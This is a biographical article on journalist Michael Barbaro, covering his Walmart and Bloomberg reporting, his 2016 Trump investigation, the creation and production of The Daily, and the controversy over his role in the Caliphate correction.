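# Michael Barbaro: newspaper reporter and host of The Daily

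## Education and newspaper reporting, to 2016

Michael Barbaro is an American journalist and the first host of The Daily, the weekday news podcast of The New York Times. In a typical episode, the host interviews a Times reporter about that reporter's work. According to Nieman Lab's *With its new daily podcast, The New York Times attempts to break* (2017), the first episode, on Donald Trump's choice of Neil Gorsuch for the Supreme Court, came out at 6 a.m. on 1 February 2017. Barbaro was then 37 and had been a newspaper reporter for more than fourteen years, covering first business and then politics.

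Barbaro grew up in North Haven, Connecticut, where he and his sister delivered the New Haven Register before school. As a teenager, he wanted to become the Times's Jerusalem bureau chief. He first reported for The Advent, the official student newspaper at Hamden Hall Country Day School, a private school close to Yale. He and a classmate, Ross Douthat, also started and ran an underground paper, La Vérité, according to the school's April 2011 alumni profile, *Meet Michael Barbaro, Class of 1998*. Douthat later became a conservative columnist at the Times, and in 2011 he returned to the school to honour Barbaro with an alumni award.

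At Yale, Barbaro reported for the Yale Daily News and became editor in chief, leading a staff of nearly 100. He graduated with a history degree in 2002 and went straight to The Washington Post as a business reporter. (The alumni profile also lists NBC News and The Miami Herald among his employers before the Times.) At the Post he covered Maryland's biotechnology industry, and many of the companies he wrote about later went bust. He described those years in a 2018 interview with the technology journalist Kara Swisher, excerpted by the trade site Talking Biz News. From biotechnology he "stumbled into the local retail beat", covering the supermarket chains Giant Food and Safeway. Both were competing with Walmart as it moved into the area, and this got Barbaro interested in Walmart. He called covering it "my ticket out of Washington" and probably the most important job he had ever done.

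### Walmart and the benefits memo

The Times hired him in 2005, and for about two years he wrote mainly about Walmart for the business section. The beat was as much political as financial, because unions and state governments were attacking Walmart, the world's largest retailer, over pay and health insurance, and the company was trying to open stores in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles against local opposition. On 24 October 2005 Barbaro reported that Walmart was about to offer its workers a cheaper health plan, in a story that KFF Health News' *Wal-Mart Revises Employee Health Benefits, Will Offer Lower-Cost Plan, HSAs* summarised. Walmart's chief executive, H. Lee Scott Jr., promoted the plan the same day, along with an energy-saving programme.

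Two days later the Times published a much less welcome story. *Wal-Mart Memo Suggests Ways to Cut Employee Benefit Costs* (Greenhouse and Barbaro, 2005) disclosed what M. Susan Chambers, Walmart's executive vice-president for benefits, had recommended to its board. Steven Greenhouse reported from New York and Barbaro from Bentonville, Arkansas, the company's home town. In the article, which Patient Privacy Rights reposted in full, they explained that someone had anonymously mailed a draft of the memo to Wal-Mart Watch, a non-profit group with union allies, and that the Times got it from the group. A draft supplied by a company's opponents is weak evidence on its own, but Walmart confirmed that the memo was genuine. When the reporters asked about it, officials gave them the updated copy that had gone to the board, and Chambers agreed to an interview.

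Walmart's spending on benefits had risen from $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion in three years, and Chambers was looking for savings of more than $1 billion a year by 2011. She recommended hiring more part-time workers, cutting the company's retirement contributions from 4 to 3 per cent of wages and charging employees more to insure their spouses. She calculated that a worker with seven years' service cost almost 55 per cent more than a worker with one year and was no more productive. The proposal that caused the most trouble was to include some physical activity in every job, such as having cashiers gather shopping carts, to put off unhealthy applicants. She argued that attracting a healthier workforce would be far easier than changing the habits of the existing one.

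She also admitted that the critics were right on some points. Forty-six per cent of the children of Walmart's 1.33 million American employees were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Chambers told Greenhouse and Barbaro, "This is not about cutting," and they also included the recommendations that would have helped workers, such as in-store clinics and a one-year wait, instead of two, before part-timers could get insurance.

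Walmart did not dispute the memo. In the Los Angeles Times article *Wal-Mart’s Memo Blurs Its Message on Benefits*, a company spokeswoman called the 46 per cent figure "unacceptable" and said the recommendations were not final. Walmart had never before acknowledged that so many of its employees' dependants relied on public assistance, and the admission came out two days after Scott had promised to make insurance affordable. Investors seem to have been unconcerned, as the share price rose 19 cents that Wednesday. The Los Angeles paper also printed figures from the memo that Greenhouse and Barbaro had left out, some of them favourable to Walmart. The company insured 48 per cent of its workers, compared with 68 per cent at large national employers and 36 per cent at other retailers. The original story compared Walmart with national employers but not with other retailers.

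Walmart also had defenders. Hollon (2005), in *Behind the Wal-Mart Memo*, complained that the press was vilifying the company for wanting healthy workers, which was one suggestion in a longer discussion of costs. He was right about the context, but Chambers had stated the suggestion's purpose herself, so reporters did not have to infer it.

According to the alumni profile, federal investigators accused a Walmart employee in 2007 of improperly eavesdropping on Barbaro's phone calls to the company, and Walmart's chief executive apologised.

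### City Hall and the campaign trail

From 2008 Barbaro covered New York's city government under Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire mayor. He revealed that the administration had steered hundreds of thousands of dollars to politically connected non-profit groups in breach of the city's contracting rules. Hamden Hall Country Day School described his speciality as "intimate portraits of the powerful", and the best-known example is an April 2010 article about Bloomberg's weekends in Bermuda.

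Bloomberg would not say when he was in Bermuda, and he had stopped aviation websites from showing the movements of his private planes, so Barbaro went there and asked people who saw him. According to Barbaro's article, which a forum member posted in full (JEK, 2010, *Mayor Mike's Bermuda retreat*), waiters, golfers, neighbours and politicians described the mayor's routine in dozens of interviews. Those who knew him best put his visits at about two a month. Barbaro also checked the mayor's public schedule and found no event after 10 a.m. on 13 of the 17 Fridays since the end of December. Planning files gave details of the $10 million house and included a letter in which Bloomberg's architect asked the Bermudan government to seal the mayor's housing records, which it refused to do.

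Barbaro connected these trips to Bloomberg's work as mayor. Early one Sunday in February, a car had hit a City Hall aide, who fell into a coma. Bloomberg spoke to the family by telephone but did not meet them until late that afternoon, after returning to New York. Bermudans told Barbaro that the mayor had been on the island that weekend. Bloomberg's spokesman said only that the mayor had a right to some privacy, while a former Bermudan premier said the mayor was never out of reach. Barbaro did not show that the city had suffered from the trips, and for some months they did Bloomberg little political harm. Then the city mishandled a snowstorm over Christmas 2010, when he was reportedly in Bermuda. By the following February, according to Bernews' *Bermuda Trip* (2011), the City Council was considering a law that would require him to tell the public whenever he left town.

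By the autumn of 2011 Barbaro was covering the presidential campaign of Mitt Romney, who became the Republican nominee the following year. Late in the 2012 race, Barbaro wrote about how Romney's speeches had changed. *Etch A Sketch EXPOSED* (2012), a post on the liberal blog Daily Kos, gleefully summarised his article. Romney had gone from stressing the need for two-parent families to praising single mothers, and from calling Barack Obama more or less a European socialist to saying that Democrats love America too. Barbaro also cited a Times/CBS poll in which a third of voters thought Romney more moderate than before his nomination. The blogger took the article as an exposure of Romney, but conceded that Barbaro had analysed the shift without criticising it.

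He went back to New York for the 2013 mayoral race, and as Bloomberg left office the Times assigned him to cover another likely presidential candidate, Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey. The Huffington Post explained that the paper already had a reporter on Hillary Clinton, years before the election, but was leaving Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio and Rand Paul to its congressional staff, so assigning a reporter to Christie alone was a bet on his chances. Carolyn Ryan, the editor behind the assignment, had earlier put Barbaro on the Bermuda story and on another about Bloomberg's love of salt despite his concern with nutrition.

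### The 2016 Trump investigation

The bet on Christie failed. By 2016 Barbaro was a national political correspondent whose stories often ran on the front page, and much of his work was about Donald Trump. On Sunday 15 May, when Trump was the presumptive Republican nominee, the paper led its front page with an investigation by Barbaro and Megan Twohey into how Trump had treated women in private. The Las Vegas Sun's reprint, *Crossing the Line*, has the full text.

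The reporting took six weeks and more than 50 interviews, with women who had worked for Trump, dated him or competed in his beauty pageants, and with men and women who had watched him over the years. The reporters also had documents, including a 1996 deposition in which Jill Harth, a former pageant promoter, testified that Trump had groped her under a restaurant table, and a memoir in which Carrie Prejean, a Miss USA contestant, described him inspecting the contestants and sorting out the ones he found attractive. Temple Taggart, Miss Utah in 1997, told the reporters that he had kissed her on the lips when they were introduced and again at Trump Tower. Much of the article consists of long quotations from the women.

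Trump spoke to the reporters by telephone for an hour, and his denials appear throughout the article. He said he was reluctant to kiss strangers on the lips. His office produced friendly emails that Harth had sent him over the past year, and the reporters noted that she had withdrawn her own lawsuit, though she stood by her claims. They also included people who thought well of him. In the 1980s he had put a woman, Barbara Res, in charge of construction, and an architect who worked with him could name no other developer who had done so. Res was grateful for the chance but also remembered him mocking her weight. Barbaro and Twohey called the result a "complex, at times contradictory portrait", which is a fair description of the article as a whole, though less so of its opening.

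The article begins with Rowanne Brewer Lane, a model who met Trump in 1990 at a pool party at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate. In her account, he led her through the house, opened some drawers and asked her to put on a swimsuit, then presented her to the guests as "a stunning Trump girl". The reporters called this "a debasing face-to-face encounter". Brewer Lane objected on Fox News the Monday after publication. She said that she had felt flattered, that Trump had never demeaned her in the months they dated, and that the reporters "spun it completely differently", according to CBS News' *Donald Trump's ex-girlfriend "very upset" about New York Times story*. The Hill's *NY Times reporters stand by Trump story* reports that she told CNN the reporters had assured her and her manager several times that the article would not be a hit piece.

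Barbaro, who had interviewed her, replied on CBS that he recalled her saying she was taken aback by the episode. On CNN he said, "We quoted her fairly and accurately." Twohey answered that the story belonged to many women and that the paper had let them tell it at length. A Times spokeswoman pointed out in a statement carried by Jewish Journal that the article went on to call the pool party the start of a "whirlwind romance".

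These replies deal with the quotations, but Brewer Lane complained mostly about how the article framed her account. That complaint was reasonable, because "debasing" was the reporters' word, nothing they quoted from her went that far, and they had put her at the top of an article about unwelcome behaviour. Her version of the facts helped Trump less than he thought. He had disputed asking her to put on a swimsuit, but on Fox she confirmed most of the scene, saying he had asked whether she had one and then whether she wanted one. Trump nevertheless told his Twitter followers that she had called the story a lie. Her objection also didn't address Harth's deposition or Taggart's account.

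The row gave Trump's supporters something to use and drew attention to Barbaro himself. Mediaite's *NY Times Reporter Who Wrote Trump-Women Piece is Hardly Objective* attacked his impartiality. Within two days of the investigation's publication, Bellstrom (2016) had predicted in *The New York Times Story About Trump and Women Is Terrifying* that it would not hurt Trump. Harth, who had declined to comment for the article, repeated her accusations in an interview that July, after Trump had called them false and libellous. Gajanan and Toh (2016) reported in *Two Women Reportedly Allege Donald Trump Touched Them Without Consent* that two more women told the Times in October that Trump had touched them without their consent. Trump won the election four weeks later. Since August Barbaro had also been hosting The Run-Up, the paper's twice-weekly podcast about the race.

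## How The Daily was started and how an episode is made

The Run-Up came out of a separate podcast unit that the Times had set up in 2016. Nieman Lab thought the Times was the first newspaper to set up such a unit with the aim of earning money from a large audience. The paper already had one successful podcast, Modern Love, which was based on a column in the Style section and made with the Boston public radio station WBUR. Kinsey Wilson, the executive in charge of digital products, called that show an exception because he did not want the unit simply to turn the newspaper into audio.

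To work out what it should do instead, the Times hired Lisa Tobin from WBUR as its first executive producer for audio. She told Poynter (2017) that she had expected to spend several months on this, but the presidential election was close, and she and Barbaro started The Run-Up almost at once. Barbaro recalled in Digiday's *‘Trying to disrupt the news’* that the audio staff approached him in August, as the party conventions were ending, though Poynter puts the start of the collaboration in June. He had hardly any radio experience and was anxious about recording two episodes a week while still reporting on the campaign. According to MediaPost's *'NYT' Debuts Political Podcast*, the first episode discussed the odds of a Hillary Clinton landslide, and its guests included the former House speaker Newt Gingrich.

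The most downloaded episode was a two-part one about Trump, based on five hours of previously unheard recordings from his biographer. On election night, Barbaro and three colleagues talked openly in the studio about what had happened and what the paper had got right and wrong. He told Nieman Lab that nothing in the next morning's paper was like that conversation, and that this got him excited about a daily show.

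The idea of a daily show seems to be older than The Run-Up. In 2016 Theo Balcomb, a producer on the public radio news programme All Things Considered, applied to be the Times's executive producer for audio, apparently the job that Tobin got. As she remembers it in The Noise Gate's *Co-creator of The Daily makes her next move*, she sent a memo listing the shows she would make in her first year, with a daily news podcast first. The Times turned her down, then called back to ask whether she wanted to make that podcast. She wanted a news show for her friends, who never listened to public radio but were hooked on the true-crime podcast Serial, and she wanted it short enough to finish every morning. She later told an audience at Barnard College that she had never doubted the idea.

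Balcomb joined in January 2017, a month before the launch. She, Barbaro, Tobin and Andy Mills, a producer from Radiolab, made up the show as they went along. Poynter called its origin "kind of an accident" and credited Tobin with recruiting the producers. Both accounts can be true, since Balcomb had the idea on paper and The Run-Up gave the Times a host and some confidence. Samantha Henig, the Times's editorial director for audio, said in Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2017) that without The Run-Up they might have waited longer to launch a daily show.

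The Times started The Daily mainly for commercial reasons. It wanted to double its digital revenue to $800 million by 2020. Wilson told Digiday that to sell subscriptions the Times had to become "a profound habit" in people's lives, and that a podcast would let them start the day with it. He also thought that listeners who got to know the reporters would take more interest in the paper. *New York Times launches daily podcast show* (2017) noted that the market was competitive but that demand for news had jumped since the election. BMW sponsored the launch, and listeners could sign up for text messages from Barbaro with his take on the news. Barbaro worried that hosting would end his newspaper byline, according to WFAE's *Charlotte Talks* (2019).

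At first the format was loose. One pilot went from the Oscar nominations to the Democrats' hopes of copying the Tea Party, with a different Times writer on each subject. The first episode focused on one story, Trump's choice of Gorsuch, a conservative appeals court judge, for a Supreme Court seat that had been empty for almost a year. Trump announced the choice on television on the evening of 31 January. Barbaro planned to make most of each episode the afternoon before and finish it in the evening, so the team must have worked late on the first one. By April the show had settled into a format of one or two stories and some closing headlines, lasting about 20 minutes.

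### Barbaro's two explanations

On launch day Barbaro talked mostly about a gap in the market. He knew of no morning news programme that people could play on demand, and he said the Times had a thousand journalists who were "really good talkers". He found broadcast news formal and sometimes stale. He wanted listeners to hear reporters work through a story and explain how they got it, and gave the example of Rukmini Callimachi, who covered terrorism. In the pilot she had taken out her phone and explained how she spent her days in chatrooms that terrorists used.

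He gave a different reason in a March 2024 lecture at the University of California, Riverside, reported in *How “The Daily” podcast tackled growing media distrust* (Ghori, 2024). He said that the show began in a "smoldering cauldron of distrust" of the media at the start of Trump's presidency, and that its makers saw closing that gap in trust as part of their mission. He mentioned Trump's phrase "the enemy of the people", scepticism about Covid vaccines and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

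In both the launch interview and the lecture, Barbaro said that reporters who show their work should replace what he calls the "voice of God", but he gave different reasons. In the interview he said people were "craving intimacy", and he didn't mention Americans who did not believe the Times. In the lecture he said those Americans were the reason for the show.

Some of this is hindsight. Trump first called the press the enemy of the American people on 17 February 2017, when The Daily was already two weeks old, and the vaccines and the Capitol attack came years later. But Barbaro was making the connection by October 2017, when he told Nieman Lab that the show could not be separated from an election that had made people question institutional wisdom. Daily Trojan's *‘The Daily’ host Michael Barbaro speaks about podcast’s growth, popularity* reports a talk in which he blamed the Times's old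 manner for public confusion about how journalism works. He was still giving the first explanation in May 2023, when he told an audience at a festival run by Crosscut (2023) that a podcast was a twist on radio and that the innovation was being able to play it at any hour.

Distrust of the media was probably one of several motives in 2017, and it looked more important as the years went on. Barbaro did not dwell on subscriptions, Wilson's first reason, in either account. He acknowledged at Riverside that mistrust of the media was still growing, so the show has not solved that problem, whatever its effect on listeners.

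### Making an episode

When Barbaro described the team's working day to Nieman Lab in October 2017, it began at about 9.30. Someone from the show went to the newsroom's morning meeting so that the team didn't miss anything. At 10.15 the team met to choose the next day's story. Sometimes an episode was already in progress, but usually they started from nothing.

They sorted the day's news into stories that could fill an episode, stories that couldn't, and borderline ones that might work as headlines at the end. Then they asked which Times reporter could tell the story, whether that reporter was free, what sound they could use besides the reporter's voice, and what idea the listener would take away. The discussion lasted half an hour to two hours, and Barbaro considered it the secret of the show. Balcomb told WABC that a great story for The Daily "takes you to a place", makes the listener feel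 something, explains the news and leads to a larger thought.

They also had to decide where to begin an episode. Barbaro complained in PBS's *Michael Barbaro*, a short 2018 monologue, that most news stories start in the middle, with a government shutdown or a missile test, when the real story began much earlier. He also liked to surprise people. After several days covering a shutdown, the show might spend half an hour on the life of the figure skater Tonya Harding. Trump's tweets did not interest him as a subject, according to The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018).

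By about noon, Barbaro and a couple of producers were on the phone to reporters. They wrote their questions only after these calls, because the reporters knew so much more than they did. Barbaro described the calls as brainstorms about what the story was and what its main idea should be. After the mass shooting in Las Vegas that month, they spoke several times to C. J. Chivers, a Times reporter and former Marine, about the weapons the gunman had used. A Daily interview is less spontaneous than it sounds, since host and guest have already discussed what the story is, although Barbaro said the conversation could still go in many directions.

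The team tried to record between one and four in the afternoon, but late news could push recording to nine at night. The studio was a former large storage closet, according to Podnews' *A look behind the scenes at The NYT's Daily*, which took the detail from the Times's own March 2018 account of the production. Barbaro would take off his watch so it wouldn't knock against the table, and turn over everyone's phones, including his own. Tobin sat across from him. In the early days, when he looked up at her, she would put her hands together and point them downwards to tell him to get back into the interview.

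The team then edited the recording, usually finishing between seven and nine in the evening. They left in some hesitations, including Barbaro's long pauses. The Times had planned episodes of 15 to 20 minutes, but by January 2020 they ran 22 to 25 minutes, just under the average American commute, according to Magzter's *The Voice of a Generation*, a copy of Matthew Schneier's profile of Barbaro in New York magazine. Balcomb had wanted the show to be short, but she came to think people would listen longer if the story deserved it.

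The producers add other sound around the interview. The show's trailer included protesters at an airport and Trump talking about his executive order, and in one later episode listeners could hear an airstrike behind a man speaking from Gaza. Maggie Haberman, a White House reporter, once walked into the studio singing an old big-band number, not knowing that the microphones were on. Tobin found a recording of the tune, and the producers put Haberman's singing around the interview. Barbaro waited until the last possible moment to tell her, texting at about ten at night, and admitted that the timing was strategic. Two outside composers wrote the theme tune after Barbaro suggested the music of the television series Westworld as a model. By the time of a behind-the-scenes episode of The Daily (2025), two Times employees, Dan Powell and Marion Lozano, were composing the show's music.

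The headlines come last, when Barbaro tells listeners what else to watch that day. The episode is released at about 6 a.m., and he said at the launch that the team would not reopen it to add something that happened at 5:45.

Barbaro took part in most of this because he was managing editor as well as host, as the credits in duPont Awards' *The Daily* show. He helped choose the stories and prepare the reporters. He also booked the guests, which is a producer's job on most radio programmes, and wrote to colleagues to invite them and again the next morning to thank them. Henig doubted that he knew how unusual this was. Barbaro did not read the advertisements. He shared the running of the show with Balcomb, the managing producer, and Tobin, the executive producer for audio, and WABC counted more than a dozen people behind each episode. Barbaro said that a piece of audio does not have one author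 in the way that a newspaper article can.

### The interviews and the "hmm"

Barbaro asks short questions, often ones a specialist might think too simple. On the night in April 2017 when the United States bombed a Syrian air base, he asked Helene Cooper, who covered the Pentagon, whether the country was now at war with Syria. She paused, then said she didn't know. The team loved the answer and kept the pause, and a couple of weeks later Barbaro asked her again. When another reporter ended a long reply with "So there's the question", Barbaro asked what the answer was.

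He also repeats what he has just heard. When a white nationalist used the phrase "cosmopolitan white nationalist" in an interview, Barbaro said it back as a question, which gave listeners time to notice how odd it was. He traces this approach to his former editor Carolyn Ryan, who told him that an interviewer is there to advocate for the audience, not to win over the guest.

Barbaro has always made small sounds of agreement while people talk, including his famous "hmm". Tobin, his producer, encouraged the habit and told him to be conscious of it, but not too conscious. She also taught him to laugh when something was funny, because otherwise the audience would not know it could laugh too. Listeners discussed the "hmm" so much online that in 2019 he wrote about it in the show's newsletter, under the heading "About Those Hmms".

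Rebecca Mead praised Barbaro's style in The New Yorker in August 2017, crediting part of the show's success to a "conversational and intimate" tone, which made the news more accessible, and to his "idiosyncratic" intonation. The emails he received support her view. Some episodes brought in a hundred or more, many of them personal, and he was proudest of those from people who still disagreed with a guest, such as a gun shop owner, but now understood him. Most people who write to a programme like it, so the emails are better evidence of how strongly listeners felt than of how many changed their minds. Schneier was less enthusiastic about what listeners learned, which he called "a kind of cocktail-party competence".

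Barbaro's distinctive manner also draws attention to him. Schneier asked whether Barbaro had made The Daily a success or the other way round, and Podcast Movement's *PodMov Daily* (2020) quoted his view that podcasts "live or die by their hosts". Such attention was strange for a newspaper that had long kept its reporters in the background. Barbaro told Nieman Lab that he might never be comfortable as a personality. He said The Daily was "not about me" and that he had not expected people to focus on how he talked or listened. He was surprised when strangers began to recognise his face.

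He was probably sincere, but the Times had wanted from the start for listeners to form attachments to its journalists. Its survey of 700 Run-Up listeners had found that they could name the journalists they cared about, and Barbaro had said that his text messages would create a "really special bond" between the listener, the show and himself as host. He had not expected so much of the attachment to be to his voice.

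Friendliness is also a risk because most of the guests are Barbaro's colleagues, and he could easily go soft on them. He had known many of them for years and had spent weekends at the beach with some, and he thought listeners could hear the warmth. But in a 2020 interview he challenged his own boss, the executive editor Dean Baquet, over the paper's coverage of the 2016 race. Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Why The New York Times is throwing out the book* praised him for it.

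Podnews' *'The Daily' offers five things to know about podcasting* (2026) lists five pieces of advice that Rachel Quester, a producer in the show's early years and now its supervising producer, gave at the Radiodays Asia conference in Jakarta. She recommended meeting the audience where they are and not trying to be the smartest person in the room, having a clear and simple mission statement, and finding someone who will invest in you, then doing the same for others. She also advised looking for new ways to tell the same story and avoiding becoming formulaic, which must be hard on a show that has come out every weekday for almost ten years.

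## Audience, the Caliphate apology and the move to several hosts

The Daily found a large audience within months. In October 2017 the Times Company announced that the show had passed 100 million downloads, and it put the audience that August at 3.8 million individual listeners. By June 2018 the show was getting 1.1 million downloads every weekday. The June figure counts files delivered in a single day, so it can't be compared directly with the August figure, which counts each listener once, probably over a whole month.

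The Daily reached 2 million downloads a day by January 2020 and kept growing through the first year of the Covid pandemic. That August Meredith Kopit Levien, now the company's chief executive, said the podcast reached more than 3.5 million people a day, far more than the printed paper. By December the Times claimed more than 4 million daily listeners, although a download shows only that a device has received the file.

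In 2018 American Public Media, which distributes programmes to public radio stations, began distributing the show as well. According to the distributor's page for the radio edition, stations are to broadcast the half-hour between 4 p.m. and midnight Eastern time, so a podcast meant for the morning became an evening programme. By January 2021 more than 200 stations carried it and it had over 2 million radio listeners a week, according to KPBS's *Public Radio Stations Rebuke 'N.Y. Times' Over Actions In Correcting 'Caliphate'* (2021). This weekly figure can't be added to the 4 million daily listeners, and some people presumably heard both versions.

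The Daily won a duPont-Columbia award, one of the main American prizes for broadcast journalism, in 2018. Columbia's journalism school credited the show with inspiring many imitators. In its list of the best podcasts of 2020, Time called Barbaro and his team "the most trusted voices in podcasting".

The best evidence of The Daily's audience in recent years is its rank on Apple Podcasts, where it was the most popular show in 2024. In the American chart for 2025, it came second to The Joe Rogan Experience (Apple, 2025). It was second again in 2026, behind the true-crime show Crime Junkie and ahead of Rogan, according to Stern (2026), in *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026*. Geo News' *Crime Junkie beats Joe Rogan to become Apple's most popular podcast* (2026) describes Rogan as having long dominated the chart, although The Daily led it in 2024. Apple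 ranks shows by listening but gives no numbers, so the charts show that The Daily has stayed near the top but not whether its audience has grown since 2021.

On Apple's other lists for 2025, the show's most popular episode was "Trump, Again", but its most shared was "The Secret Power of Siblings". The Daily also ranked first among shows with paying subscribers, a year after the Times started selling podcast subscriptions through Apple and Spotify.

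### The Caliphate affair

In the spring of 2018, the Times released Caliphate, a 12-part podcast about the Islamic State, or ISIS. Its host was Rukmini Callimachi, the terrorism reporter whom Barbaro had held up as a model at The Daily's launch. The main character was Shehroze Chaudhry, a young Canadian who called himself Abu Huzayfah. He told Callimachi that he had joined ISIS in Syria and carried out executions. Sam Dolnick, an assistant managing editor, introduced the series as reporting with "more transparency than we ever have before".

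There were doubts about Chaudhry's account from the start. He had already told Canadian news outlets that he had joined ISIS but had killed nobody, and he repeated the denial after the podcast caused an uproar in Canada's Parliament. Callimachi argued that her team had reached him before the police did, when he still thought he had got away with it. The sixth episode examined contradictions in his dates, but its makers looked for other dates that would fit his story. The series won a Peabody, the first for any Times podcast (PBS, *'Caliphate' podcast didn't meet standards, The New York Times says*, 2020), and was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize. The Times defended the series until September 2020, when Canadian police arrested Chaudhry and accused him of a terrorism hoax.

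The Times then investigated both Chaudhry and its own reporting, and published the results on 18 December. Mark Mazzetti, an investigative correspondent, led a team that rechecked Chaudhry's story and found no evidence that he had killed anyone, joined ISIS or even been to Syria. Dean Murphy, a senior investigative editor, reviewed how the series had been made and concluded that Callimachi and her editors had repeatedly failed to push hard enough to verify his claims, though they had not been dishonest. The executive editor, Dean Baquet, took part of the blame. He told NPR that "we fell in love" with the idea of a confessing ISIS member (KPBS, *'New York Times' Retracts Core Of Hit Podcast Series 'Caliphate' On ISIS*, 2020). He also said that senior editors were less comfortable with audio than with print and had deferred to the podcast team. The Times returned the Peabody and moved Callimachi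 off the terrorism beat, but left the episodes online with an editor's note.

Barbaro became involved because the Times wanted to make its correction to Caliphate in podcast form. He read an audio version of the note, which now played before every episode, and interviewed Baquet and Mazzetti for a special half-hour programme. In it Baquet said that senior editors normally put ambitious work through tremendous scrutiny but had not done so with Caliphate, as Washington Examiner's *New York Times* (2020) reported. The Times released the programme to Caliphate's listeners and not to the much larger audience of The Daily, although it promoted the programme on its home page.

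Barbaro's omissions in the Baquet interview caused the trouble. NPR's media correspondent, David Folkenflik, set them out on 24 December in *Host of 'The Daily' Clouds 'N.Y. Times' Effort To Restore Trust* (2020), carried by Connecticut Public. Barbaro was engaged to Lisa Tobin, the executive producer of Caliphate, who had also been executive producer of The Daily. Andy Mills, who had helped to start The Daily, appeared on the air with Callimachi throughout Caliphate. The Daily had even run the first episodes of the series, which Barbaro had introduced as the work of "the team that brought you The Daily". Gossip columns and The Hollywood Reporter had written about the engagement, but a listener to the Baquet interview would not necessarily have known about it.

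On the day of the correction, Barbaro also privately pressed at least four journalists to soften their criticism. They included Folkenflik and the NPR host Lulu Garcia-Navarro, whom he urged to show restraint because she was hurting people's feelings at the Times. He sent several messages to Erik Wemple, the media critic of The Washington Post, especially about Wemple's use of the word "retract".

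Barbaro disputed that word in public too. "The NYT did not retract the series," he wrote on Twitter, in an exchange preserved by Twitchy's *You might want to sit down for this one …*. He had a point, and NPR changed its headline to say that the paper had retracted the "core" of Caliphate. But when NPR asked Baquet whether it was a retraction, he said he thought it was for the parts about Chaudhry. Those parts made up most of the series: by NPR's count, Chaudhry's story took up the prologue and seven of the ten chapters, and two other chapters mentioned him. The remaining chapter was about a Yazidi girl whom ISIS had held captive.

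Wemple thought Barbaro's ties to the series should have disqualified him from the interview. Folkenflik listed other Times journalists with broadcasting experience who could have done it, among them Kara Swisher and Andrew Ross Sorkin. He also saw a similarity to Caliphate itself, where editors had trusted a star too much. Folkenflik had his own connections to the story, since he was reporting on messages he had received and his wife's company had made two podcast series for the Times. He disclosed both to his readers, and the critics thought Barbaro should have made the same kind of disclosure to his listeners.

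Stations that broadcast the show also complained. On 11 January 2021 the Public Radio Program Directors Association sent the Times a letter on behalf of more than 20 of them, including stations in Los Angeles, Chicago, Seattle and Washington. They accepted that the paper had corrected the journalism but objected to Barbaro's part in the correction. They wrote that his actions "call his general credibility into question" and asked how listeners could trust an interviewer with undisclosed ties to ask difficult questions. APM, the show's distributor, had worked on the letter with them and sent it to the Times.

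The stations also objected to how the paper had treated Mills. Women at New York Public Radio, and later at the Times, had complained that he was demeaning or dismissive towards them, and he had apologised for his earlier behaviour. Mills co-hosted an episode of The Daily three days after the Baquet interview, whereas Callimachi had lost her beat.

Dolnick answered the next day. He conceded that the timing of Mills's episode was a mistake and said the paper took the complaints against Mills seriously. He wrote that "Michael deeply regrets" the private messages, and added that editors had discussed their expectations with Barbaro. But he defended the silence about Tobin. His letter, as quoted in MediaPost's *'New York Times' Admits Fault In Handling 'Caliphate' Correction* (2021), described the programme as "an audio version of our editors' note, not an accountability interview", and Baquet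 had already given NPR an accountability interview. Editors therefore saw no need to mention the relationship.

This is a weak defence. In December a Times spokeswoman had said the programme was meant to give podcast listeners the same "transparency and accountability" as readers. An interview also implies independent questioning, which a written editor's note does not. If the programme was only a note, Baquet could have read it out himself. Barbaro had challenged Baquet in an interview earlier that year, so listeners had some reason to expect the same again.

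Media Confidential (2021), drawing on a Vulture report, recorded that at least four stations stopped broadcasting The Daily. Houston Public Media was the first, citing Barbaro's undisclosed connection, followed by KUT in Austin, Marfa Public Radio and KCRW in Los Angeles. At least 200 stations had carried the show, and the Times said it hoped those that dropped it would reconsider.

Barbaro had declined to comment in December. On Saturday 16 January he apologised on Twitter for messaging critics and for blocking some of them. He wrote that both actions had suggested "that questions and criticism weren't welcome" when he should have been open to examining the paper's shortcomings, and added, "I failed. I'm sorry." The Daily Beast's *‘Daily’ Host Apologizes After Public Radio Stations Blast New York Times* does not quote him apologising for conducting the interview. The paper's answer on disclosure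 was still the one Dolnick had given.

### From one host to three

Wemple had said Barbaro was chosen for the Baquet interview because "he is the voice of The New York Times". That was close to true for the show's first five years. In March 2022 the Times made Sabrina Tavernise a second host, after she had filled in for Barbaro and reported for the show on subjects including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She announced in December 2024 that she was going back to reporting, and left the show in March 2025.

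The company announced her successors on 24 April. Dolnick, Szuchman and colleagues told staff in *Natalie Kitroeff and Rachel Abrams Join the 'The Daily' as Co-Hosts* that they had been looking for one journalist who was quick, comfortable with any topic, and able to be both steely and sympathetic, and that they had found two. Kitroeff had spent five years as an international correspondent and ran the Mexico City bureau, where she covered drug cartels and official corruption. Abrams had been on the team that won a 2018 Pulitzer for exposing sexual harassment. She first met the makers of The Daily when they produced an episode about one of her sources. Both women had already been guest hosts. They officially joined on 3 June in a nine-minute episode, *The New Co-Hosts of 'The Daily'* (GoLoud, 2025).

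The company said it wanted several hosts because the arrangement had already worked. Over the previous year, according to the statement in WLRN's *The New York Times adds two new co-hosts to its popular 'Daily'* (2025), it had "allowed the team to experiment and innovate". Joe Kahn, who had succeeded Baquet as executive editor, said in MediaPost's *Natalie Kitroeff and Rachel Abrams Join 'The Daily' As Co-Hosts* that the show had become "even more vibrant" when Tavernise joined Barbaro. The announcements did not mention Caliphate, but companies seldom give unflattering reasons in announcements of this kind. Three hosts can also share a schedule that has grown to six episodes a week, and the show depends less on any one of them if that person leaves or gets into trouble.

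Having several hosts also lets them talk to each other on the show. In February 2026, Barbaro, who is not much interested in football, discussed the Super Bowl with Kitroeff, a keen Philadelphia Eagles fan, on The Sunday Daily, the weekend edition.

Barbaro remains one of the three hosts. The Daily's description, as of the 30 October 2026 episode, names him first, followed by Abrams and Kitroeff. He has stayed while other well-known Times journalists have left. *The Times’ Talent Trap* (Korach, 2026) lists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton of Hard Fork among the departures, along with Barbaro's old classmate Ross Douthat, who went to the CBS programme 60 Minutes.

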